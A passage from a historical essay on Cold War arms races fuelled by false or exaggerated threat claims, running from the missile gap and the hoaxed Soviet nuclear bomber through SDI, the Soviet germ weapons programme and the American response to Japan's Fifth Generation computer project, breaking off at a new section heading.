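The Soviet Union had only about 100 ICBM launchers at the end of 1963, so even the army and navy forecasts were far too high. The order of the forecasts matches what each service stood to gain, since the air force would operate the new American ICBMs and the army and navy had to compete with it for money. That does not prove that anyone distorted a figure, and the army and navy guessed too high despite having a reason to guess low.

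The analysts had little direct evidence about Soviet missiles. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) explained that its figures for Soviet bombers came from good information about production and air force units. Its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how Soviet officers thought and how the Soviet Union usually planned its weapons. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made matters worse by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He had good reason to encourage the Americans to overestimate his missile force, because their overestimate could help deter an attack.

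Photographs from the first spy satellites settled the question. The intelligence agencies reported a "sharp downward revision" to 10–25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), an estimate the State Department later published. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, recalling that the Soviet Union had "exactly four ICBMs" against about forty American ones. Ellsberg attributed the figure of four to the 1961 estimate, but its published conclusions give 10–25.

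The same photographs strongly supported the agencies' existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States. The first Soviet ICBM took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site, so Khrushchev built very few and waited for a better design. American analysts had worried most about missiles that could reach the United States, and seem to have assumed that Soviet planners would also give priority to building them.

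### What the missile gap bought

The Soviet Union was developing ICBMs, as claimed, but the claim that it was deploying them by the hundred was false. Both claims affected American spending, though they did not start the American missile programmes. The Atlas ICBM had received the highest national priority in 1955, and the navy began work on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, in 1956. After Sputnik, Eisenhower sped up both and approved a third missile, Minuteman, which was cheap enough to build in large numbers.

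Officials knew by September 1961 that the missile gap claim was false, so the best test of its influence is what they did afterwards. That month, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying more missiles and aircraft for 1963 to 1967. In December 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that his advice on any reasonable estimate of the forces required was to "double it and buy it", according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). A year later he told NATO ministers that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in 24 months (*NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks by Secretary McNamara*, 1963). By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers.

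The missile gap therefore helps to explain why the United States hurried to build missiles between 1957 and 1961, but it is a poor explanation for the size of the force that followed. The country built some of that force because it sensibly wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and some for political reasons. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the air force wanted far more Minutemen than it got. McNamara's greatest fear was having too few missiles.

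It is harder to establish how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet Union then began building ICBMs in quantity, had about 900 launchers by September 1968 and overtook the United States soon afterwards. On one reading, the Americans' mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was building hundreds of ICBMs was close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it led them to build a thousand of their own, which led the Soviet Union to do what they had feared. But it is hard to show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have stopped at a few dozen. It had been surrounded by American bomber bases since the 1950s and had wanted a good ICBM for years. The Cuban crisis had humiliated its leaders, and by the mid-1960s its engineers had missiles fit for mass production. The American build-up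 probably made the Soviet one larger and faster, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause.

### The nuclear-powered bomber

On 1 December 1958 Aviation Week (1958), an American trade magazine, ran a story headed "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". A newspaper report from the next day, kept in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes a delta-winged aircraft with two ordinary jets to help it take off and two nuclear engines, each producing about 70,000 pounds of thrust, in housings 36 feet long. According to the magazine, the bomber might be fully operational within two years.

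The United States had been working on such an aircraft since 1946. A reactor could in principle keep a bomber in the air for days, but the shielding the crew needed was extremely heavy. Between 1955 and 1957 the air force flew a small reactor in a modified B-36 bomber to test shielding, but the reactor did not power the engines. By late 1958 the programme was spending about $100 million a year and had not flown a nuclear-powered aircraft.

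In an editorial that Time quoted, Aviation Week complained that the Soviets had "beaten us needlessly to a significant technical punch." The Pentagon was sceptical. When reporters asked Eisenhower about the story on 10 December, he said there was "no reliable evidence of any kind" of such a flight. Ingenium, a Canadian museum organization, suggests that Eisenhower and his defence secretary knew the article was meant to win support for the American programme. It also notes that the aircraft in the story closely resembled the Myasishchev M-50, a real Soviet bomber with ordinary jet engines. *1958*, a later Aviation Week retrospective, describes the report as an elaborate hoax that helped to extend funding for nuclear aircraft research by a few years.

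The programme's strongest supporters in Congress sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, where engineers tested the reactors, committee members knew that the aircraft promised for 1963 would be slow and unfit for combat. They wanted it anyway, because flying one before the Soviet Union did had great psychological appeal. Because they sought prestige, the military's doubts about the aircraft's usefulness mattered little to them.

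Before leaving office, Eisenhower suggested cancelling one of the two reactor designs. Kennedy cancelled the whole programme in March 1961, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a long way off. By then, ICBMs could do the same job faster. The *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, by the US government's auditors at the GAO, puts the total cost at about $1 billion.

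The hoax did not cause most of that spending, because it appeared twelve years after the work began. At the rate of spending that Time gave, the false report cost about $230 million if the programme would otherwise have ended at once. The true figure is probably lower, because Eisenhower's government had not planned to abandon basic research, and contractors and a congressional committee already supported the programme.

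The Soviet Union had its own nuclear aircraft project, and American work influenced it. According to a Russian account cited in a CIA journal article, Soviet intelligence officers concluded from an American test flight in December 1955 that the shielding had worked and that the United States was making progress towards a nuclear bomber. This encouraged Soviet planners, although their government had already ordered design studies that August. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union flew a modified Tu-95 bomber carrying a reactor, much as the Americans had done, and then also abandoned the project.

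Each country took the other's experiments as a reason to continue with an aircraft that neither could make useful. But the Soviet work began before the false American report of 1958, so the report did not cause it. The report therefore fails the test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. It only led to wasted money, and fairly little compared with the missiles.

### McNamara and Wohlstetter

McNamara (1967) drew a general theory from these years in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave in San Francisco on 18 September. He said that whatever American and Soviet planners intended, steps by one side, or even steps it might realistically take, "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race. He also argued that security required assuming "a worst plausible case" about an enemy's strength and intentions. In the terms of the earlier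 model, a planner who does this acts as though p, the probability that the rival is racing, were close to 1. McNamara admitted that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known in 1961 what the Soviet Union planned.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at RAND, attacked the theory in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He called it a "portentous tautology", because no evidence could count against it if any Soviet weapon was treated as a reaction to some American one, whatever its timing or purpose. A race driven by exaggerated fears should also have produced high forecasts and rising budgets. Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that American defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most had been too low. American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had meanwhile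 fallen.

A declassified memorandum, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, supports him on the forecasts. In it, McNamara raised the expected number of Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1968 financial year from the 1965 intelligence estimate of 514–582 to between 600 and 700. Even the higher forecast was too low, since the Soviet Union had about 900 soon after the 1968 financial year ended.

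However, Wohlstetter's evidence starts after the missile gap. The forecasts made between 1958 and early 1961, which shaped the start of the American build-up, were far too high. Those of the mid-1960s were too low, perhaps because analysts who had exaggerated once were anxious not to do it again. These errors don't establish a general rule about how governments see their rivals, and they offer little support for a claim that someone is overestimating China today.

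The weakest part of McNamara's theory is its claim that reactions follow "necessarily". Germany did not react to the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union kept building ICBMs after the United States stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, and Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, remarked that it built up whether or not the Americans did. Supporters of new American weapons still cite this record. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank, complained that critics of nuclear modernization had repeated the action-reaction story since the 1960s with little attention to the history.

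But low forecasts do not show that the two sides ignored each other. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, yet described each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (October 1963), American agencies judged that Soviet leaders were building the forces they thought appropriate for deterring the West, supporting their political aims and fighting a war if one came. The forces that seem appropriate for deterrence depend on what the other side has, and the American missile force was then growing quickly. Forecasters who underestimated its effect on Soviet plans would have produced low figures like those Wohlstetter found.

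## Missile defence and Soviet germ weapons, 1969–1992

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan ended a televised defence of his military budget by asking American scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete", as Time's *Reagan for the Defense* records. The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied ways of shooting down Soviet missiles in flight, including lasers and particle beams in orbit. Critics called it Star Wars. A historical note published with Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983) says the programme had cost more than $60 billion by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

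The Soviet Union began to build a Star Wars of its own and then largely stopped, although under McNamara's action-reaction theory it should have built one.

### Beam weapons, real and imagined

A false claim about a Soviet weapon helped win funding for some of the research behind SDI. In 1977 General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of US Air Force intelligence, said publicly that the Soviet Union was developing a particle-beam weapon near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Aviation Week, which in 1958 had reported a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber that did not exist, wrote that such a weapon might soon neutralize the entire American missile force. President Carter, his defence secretary and the CIA rejected the claim.

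Keegan's evidence came largely from satellites. They had photographed a 700-foot building, huge steel spheres to be buried in granite, and tank cars of liquid hydrogen, and had detected large hydrogen flames. Keegan's supporters thought the spheres would store energy for the beam. Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, explains that the site was for testing nuclear rocket engines and the spheres were tanks for their hydrogen fuel. The United States had already cancelled its nuclear rocket, and Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested the Soviets might be testing one. If analysts assumed that the Soviets would not pursue what the United States had dropped, they were mirror-imaging too.

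According to Pike, the uproar still gave Carter's government the political impetus to expand its beam-weapon research. DARPA began work on a chemical laser in 1978, a targeting system in 1979 and large optics in 1980, and these projects later became the basis of SDI. The dates are consistent with Pike's account, but they don't show how much of this work DARPA would have started anyway. The claim also reached the Soviet Union. One American visitor heard that young Russian scientists had been thrilled to get jobs at Semipalatinsk in the 1980s, expecting to work on "Keegan's beam", and were disappointed to find it didn't exist.

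Reagan's government made a similar claim about lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test site in Kazakhstan. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) describes what an American group saw there in July 1989. One laser system combined 19 ruby lasers of five watts each. The other was a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser that lost at least nine-tenths of its power before the beam left the building. The operators used punch cards to feed the computers and had never managed to track a satellite continuously. A huge underground room nearby was empty. It had been intended around 1970 for a high-powered laser that the Soviets abandoned at an early stage.

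The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the visitors thought the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. The Pentagon said its estimate had not changed. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, fairly objects that the Soviets could have removed anything secret before the visit. Benford also cites a one-megawatt laser that they launched in 1987, but this appears to be wrong. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, describes the spacecraft as a mock-up with some working equipment, including a low-power laser for aiming. The Soviet Union did have a long history of missile-defence research and a working system around Moscow. It had also run a large programme to develop lasers for missile defence, which it ended in 1978 because they could not destroy a warhead.

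### What Moscow feared

Soviet leaders objected to SDI at once. A missile defence too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and so make such a strike more tempting.

Soviet leaders also feared that the United States would use missile defence technology to attack. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have neglected this fear and that it explains why Soviet officials spoke of "space-strike weapons". In June 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wrote to Reagan that it made no difference whether missiles or lasers carried out a disarming first strike, except that lasers could do it almost instantly. The same year two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could also burn down cities.

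Physicists who briefed the State Department in 1986 accepted that SDI weapons could feasibly attack targets on the ground, but considered them much less effective than nuclear weapons. Reagan therefore assured Gorbachev that attacking the ground was not the purpose of SDI. But Gorbachev had already written that neither side could rely on assurances of good intentions when its security was at stake. The two governments faced a security dilemma, because each had some grounds for its view of what the technology might do and neither could prove what it intended.

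### Old projects under a new label

Podvig reconstructed the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The response began slowly. In the third quarter of 1983 the commission that oversaw the arms industry held about 20 meetings, none on anything that could be linked to SDI. It then asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

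The design bureaus were more enthusiastic, because an American programme was a good argument for funding their own. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research, D-20 for defences on the ground and SK-1000 for weapons in space. They were meant to have the technology for a multi-layered defence ready by 1995 in case the country needed one, but the government did not commit to deploying it. Most of the projects were already under way, as these examples from Podvig's account show.

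| Project | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A-135 and A-235 | Defending Moscow and other centres | Approved in 1978 |
| S-550 | Defending missile silos and other key sites | Continued a project from the early 1960s |
| Skif | Attacking satellites with a laser in orbit | 1976 |
| Kaskad | Attacking satellites with interceptors in orbit | 1976 |
| Naryad-V | Attacking satellites with missiles from the ground | New in 1985 |
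| Kamin | Space mines | New in 1985 |

SK-1000 also took in nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite programme, including the Mir space station. Podvig suggests that the industry bundled them with the response to SDI to make their funding more secure. The packages' combined budgets were enormous, but much of the money was for things the country was building anyway, so they are poor evidence of how much SDI cost the Soviet Union.

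The American programme did change Soviet plans for Skif, a laser platform meant for orbit. The laser was years late, but in 1985 the government ordered the designers to fly a mock-up as early as 1986. By the time it was ready, Gorbachev was trying to persuade Reagan to keep weapons out of space, and a Soviet laser platform in orbit would have embarrassed him. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft took off that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

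### The cheaper answer

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the summit, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, asked for ways to defeat an American shield. The resulting plans, approved in 1987, mostly used proven technology. Faster-burning engines would give the defence less time to attack a rising missile. Rotating the missile would spread a laser's heat over its surface. Decoys would confuse the sensors. One design split a missile into as many as ten parts early in its flight to give the defence many more targets.

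Another programme would attack the American satellites directly. The Soviets estimated that it would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000, though the comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates the saving because SK-1000 included so much unrelated work.

In the simplest arms-race models, including the table of payoffs discussed earlier, a state can only race or hold back. The Soviet Union had a third choice, to counter its rival's weapon for much less than the weapon would cost. Once its leaders were confident of this, they could let the Americans continue. Westwick quotes Gorbachev telling Reagan in Washington in 1987, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

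Podvig and Westwick differ over how quickly the fear faded. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders had effectively dropped the issue by that summit, while Westwick points out that they kept linking SDI to talks on long-range missiles until 1989. Both agree that the system alarmed Soviet leaders for years, although Soviet scientists doubted it would work.

Podvig found no evidence that the Soviet response to SDI put measurable extra strain on the economy, although some American writers credit SDI with winning the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Most of the new Soviet projects never got past the planning stage. Because Soviet cost figures are unreliable, Podvig relied mainly on what the country tested and deployed. This is a reasonable substitute, but it could miss spending on research.

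SDI also failed to persuade the Soviet Union to give up on missiles, as some of its supporters had hoped it would. Soviet designers used it to justify new missiles and a gliding warhead, which they flew in 1990. Russia tested the warhead again in 2004 as an answer to a later American defence. Podvig thinks that without the arms-control talks, the arms race would have gone another round whether or not SDI worked. The cheap countermeasures made restraint possible, but the Soviet leadership also needed the talks to give it a reason to overrule its own industry.

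### The germ weapons treaty and Biopreparat

With germ weapons, the United States did the opposite and gave up a capability it already had. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union at first opposed it, then negotiated a final text with the United States that left out the on-site inspections and the ban on research that Britain had proposed. Countries began signing the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, on 10 April 1972.

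A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A secret order created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization whose scientists were to use the new methods of genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and more resistant to drugs. Together with three ministries, it ran 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight plants, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons, were ready to start making germ agents in an emergency. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, though its stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains.

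Western governments had reason to suspect a Soviet germ weapons programme from 1979, when anthrax broke out downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow the following May, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, continued to deny the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted it in 1992. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories but never did.

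Those who warned in 1972 that the Soviet Union would cheat were right. American restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to hold back, and the treaty gave the United States no way to detect the cheating.

### Did Moscow believe the Americans were cheating?

Soviet officials may have had the same suspicion about the United States. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, all of whom had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured an American germ warfare laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial.

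American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and germ weapons. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had made this deception "a little too clever". After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. The false reports reached Moscow while officials there were deciding whether to expand their own germ weapons programme.

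In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as suggesting that the false belief may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, since the deception might have expanded the anthrax work without influencing that decision.

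The evidence cannot settle whether the deception influenced the Soviet decision. Leitenberg notes that Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. His interviews with former officials and senior scientists are better evidence, because these people had an obvious motive to blame the Americans and he still concluded that the deception made no difference. However, very few people knew why the leadership had acted, and the records from 1969 to 1971 remain secret.

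There is a stronger case that people inside the Soviet Union used the American threat to get what they wanted. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the party leadership, wanted money to catch up. Pasechnik heard from friends that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memo around 1970 urging it to use genetic engineering for weapons. Another story, which may be apocryphal, has Ovchinnikov saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". But most of the scientists interviewed considered him the most influential advocate of the new programme.

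His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme when some officers wanted to close it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had merely moved their work to universities and companies. In 1970 an American army journal had published an article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Soviet officers may have assumed the same about the American article, which would be another case of mirror-imaging.

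The Soviet belief in a secret American programme was false after 1969, and it may have increased Soviet spending. The United States did not know the scale of the Soviet programme and never restarted its own, so the belief was not self-fulfilling. The Soviet Union would probably have pursued germ weapons without it. Soviet work on them began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had a programme, and in 1971 Soviet generals were also worried about China. The generals habitually copied American technology, so they might have wanted genetic engineering even if they had believed that Nixon had ended the American programme.

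### Cost, secrecy and who gained

The United States could give up germ weapons without the Soviet Union doing the same because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If a state does better by holding back alone than by racing alongside a rival, which is not the case in the earlier table, it should hold back even when it is certain that the rival will race. American officials seem to have judged germ weapons in roughly this way, since they thought the weapons had little military use. Giving them up was still risky. Zilinskas believes that NATO countries were poorly prepared for the diseases the Soviet Union was developing, and Washington knew too little about the programme to weigh that danger.

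SDI was easier for outsiders to judge than a germ weapons programme. Congress debated it, and American physicists published their doubts and discussed them with Velikhov's colleagues. A shield in space would have needed years of visible testing, so the Soviet Union could wait before responding. A germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and Biopreparat hid behind a large civilian industry that made drugs and animal feed. Opening a laboratory to visitors, as the Americans did in 1972, could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere.

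In both cases Soviet weapons designers and scientists gained from a threatening picture of the United States. The advocates of SDI-style weapons had to compete with well-placed sceptics such as Velikhov, and later with diplomats who wanted a treaty. Secrecy protected the germ programme from such opposition. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft to 15 people proposing to exchange some information about germ weapons with the Americans. The defence minister objected, and the ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Two Central Committee staff members complained that the diplomat responsible had "no right to disclose" such information even within the government. One of them was Kataev, whose papers later showed how internal debate had led the Soviet Union not to match SDI.

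## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American response, 1981–1993

Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project at a public conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and invited foreign researchers to take part. Although the project was more open than the Soviet weapons programmes, which US intelligence tracked through satellite photographs and defectors, Americans still disagreed about what Japan was building and how much it mattered. Alarm about the project helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win about $1 billion for military AI.

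### What Japan planned

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which directed Japan's industrial policy, began planning the Fifth Generation project in 1979. At the time, engineers grouped computers into generations by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to chips holding many thousands of transistors. The name "fifth generation" referred to computers that did not yet exist.

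*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) condenses a later account of the planning by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's research centre. The planners held well over a hundred meetings and settled their objectives by the end of 1980. Japan's computer makers had largely caught up with foreign ones, and officials now wanted original research that other countries could also use, even though such research was more likely to fail.

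The new computers would do "knowledge information processing", which meant drawing conclusions from stored facts and rules. The planners chose logic programming for this. Instead of listing the steps to carry out, as in an ordinary program, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer looks for a chain of those facts and rules that answers a question. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, Ben is Carl's father and a father's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Each step in the chain is an inference. European researchers had developed the method and its main language, Prolog, in the 1970s.

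Most computers then carried out one instruction at a time. The Japanese planned a prototype with about 1,000 processors working in parallel to make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. In 1982 the government set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work in three stages over ten years. Kazuhiro Fuchi, a government computer scientist, led the research. Japan had separate national projects for supercomputers and robots, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

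### How Americans read the plan

The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made the project famous in the United States with their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The book predicted that building such programs would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble unless it organized a programme to compete with Japan's.

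John McCarthy, who had named AI and invented Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used, was much calmer. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that they could make computers use knowledge intelligently within ten years, because that required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. The project had only about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and on loan from computer companies for three years. McCarthy complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive.

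McCarthy also opposed an American programme modelled on Apollo. The managers of the moon landings could plan the whole project in advance and cut any work that did not serve the plan. He thought doing the same in AI would be disastrous, because nobody could predict which research would matter. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. He pointed out that in 1960 the government had refused to support the approach that later led to modern integrated circuits.

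American visitors tended to judge the project by their own goals. Feigenbaum saw a bid to dominate expert systems. McCarthy, who worked on giving computers common sense, asked at ICOT who was working on that and was disappointed to hear that nobody was. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, thought Japan mainly wanted machines to translate languages. This is a mild form of mirror-imaging, though MITI had invited it by describing its aims vaguely. McCarthy's question was also fair, since he understood common-sense reasoning to be one of the project's goals.

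The verdict on the Fifth Generation project depended partly on the standard used to judge it. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro reported in 1982 that the Japanese wanted to build useful systems and also to refute the accusation that they only exploited knowledge from abroad. He quoted that report when he evaluated the project ten years later (Shapiro 1992). Judged as original research, the project could be a success even if nobody bought its computers.

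### Selling Strategic Computing

DARPA's computer scientists had wanted more money before Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. Robert Kahn, who had helped design the network that led to the internet, agreed to run the agency's computing office in 1979 only if its budget grew. DARPA had reduced funding for basic AI research in the mid-1970s, and Kahn believed chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress. By 1982 the office's budget had recovered to $82 million.

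In September 1982 Kahn proposed a new programme costing $648–730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Roland and Shiman found that he expected Japan to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. DARPA commissioned their history and then stopped funding it.

Japan in fact spent much less. ICOT's budget for its first three years was 8 billion yen, or about $33 million at the exchange rates of the time. Kahn's office had more than twice that in 1982 alone, although it did not spend all of it on AI. Kahn was describing Japan's plans, and MITI had to bargain with the finance ministry for every year's budget, so the claim may have reflected spending that MITI hoped for but the finance ministry never funded.

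In his next draft, in May 1983, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the threat but kept the technical core of chips, parallel computers and AI. He still called the programme "a fifth generation activity", and one of its targets was to raise the speed of logic machines from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million by 1990. The 100 million figure matched the bottom of Japan's target range, so the Japanese plan may have influenced what Kahn proposed to build. But DARPA probably had other reasons for wanting the programme, since it could change the rival and keep the same technical plan.

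Kahn wanted to fund a "technology base" of laboratories, equipment and trained researchers, and see what they made possible. He compared demanding exact results in advance to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they would find before they set out. Cooper, who had come from the space industry and run a NASA centre, thought Congress would pay only for specific products with deadlines. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), offered one product to each of the armed services. The table shows what DARPA promised and what became of it, according to Roland and Shiman.

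| Product | Promise in 1983 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (army) | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University continued with research vehicles |
| Pilot's associate (air force) | Help a pilot with navigation, communication and tactics | Demonstrated in 1992, but not in operational use by the end of the 1990s |
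| Battle management (navy) | Assess enemy forces, propose options and explain them | The navy got two useful planning and analysis systems |

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Its planned budgets for the first three years totaled $295 million, about nine times what ICOT received in its first three years. The plan's executive summary did not mention Japan. In it, DARPA argued that American forces needed intelligent machines to hold out against larger armies and to cope with an enemy's unexpected tactics.

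DARPA estimated that the land vehicle it had promised would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by a Defense Science Board panel, compared a laboratory demonstration that had 100 rules and a day to answer with a life-or-death task that needed 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. The panel approved of using the three products to drive the research, but its members disagreed about how soon such systems would work. They also noted that nobody had asked them to study the competition with Japan.

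### How Congress used Japan

Japan's project mattered most in Congress. Feigenbaum told a House committee that the age of reasoning machines was inevitable, and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan. DARPA had supported his research for years, and two companies he had helped found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won Strategic Computing contracts. Feigenbaum stood to gain if Congress believed his testimony, though this does not show that he was insincere.

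In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper had asked for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista recommended "a substantially higher" sum.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan by then and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and on the wrong path. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he admitted to Roland and Shiman years later, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. He already knew how the Japanese project had ended when he said this, and may have exaggerated his earlier scepticism. Kahn named a different rival in each of two drafts, which is better evidence because the drafts date from the time. President Reagan signed the bill funding the programme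 in December 1983.

The certainty trough fits part of this story. McCarthy and Kahn, who knew the technology well, had more doubts about the Japanese threat than Battista, who relied on experts. But Feigenbaum knew both the technology and the Japanese researchers well and was the most alarmed.

The American response also turned Japan's civilian project into an argument for weapons research, although ICOT had no robot vehicles or battle plans. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility accused DARPA of working towards "killer robots". DARPA described its land vehicle as a scout, but the group expected it to become a robot tank.

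### Companies and governments band together

American companies responded to Japan with their own money. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called together the leaders of 18 firms, partly because Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had been warning them about Japan. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), through which competing companies shared research on software, chips and computer design. MCC opened in 1983 with 19 members and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. Many members did not want government money, which they associated with red tape and interference, but Congress helped by relaxing antitrust rules for joint research in 1984.

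Britain began its Alvey programme in 1983, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry over five years. The European Community followed with ESPRIT, whose first phase cost about 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), split equally between the Community and industry. Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London who had read an early draft of the Japanese plan, attributed both programmes to the 1981 conference. He recalled in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that government delegations went home believing that Japan might come to lead the world in computers and that it had a fundamentally better way of organizing industrial research.

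The second conclusion had the more lasting effect. Treleaven thought that European universities and companies had hardly worked together before Alvey and ESPRIT, even within one country. Afterward, joint research became the usual way for governments to support computing. Europe could benefit from copying Japan's methods even if its beliefs about Japan's computers were wrong.

### What the Japanese project delivered

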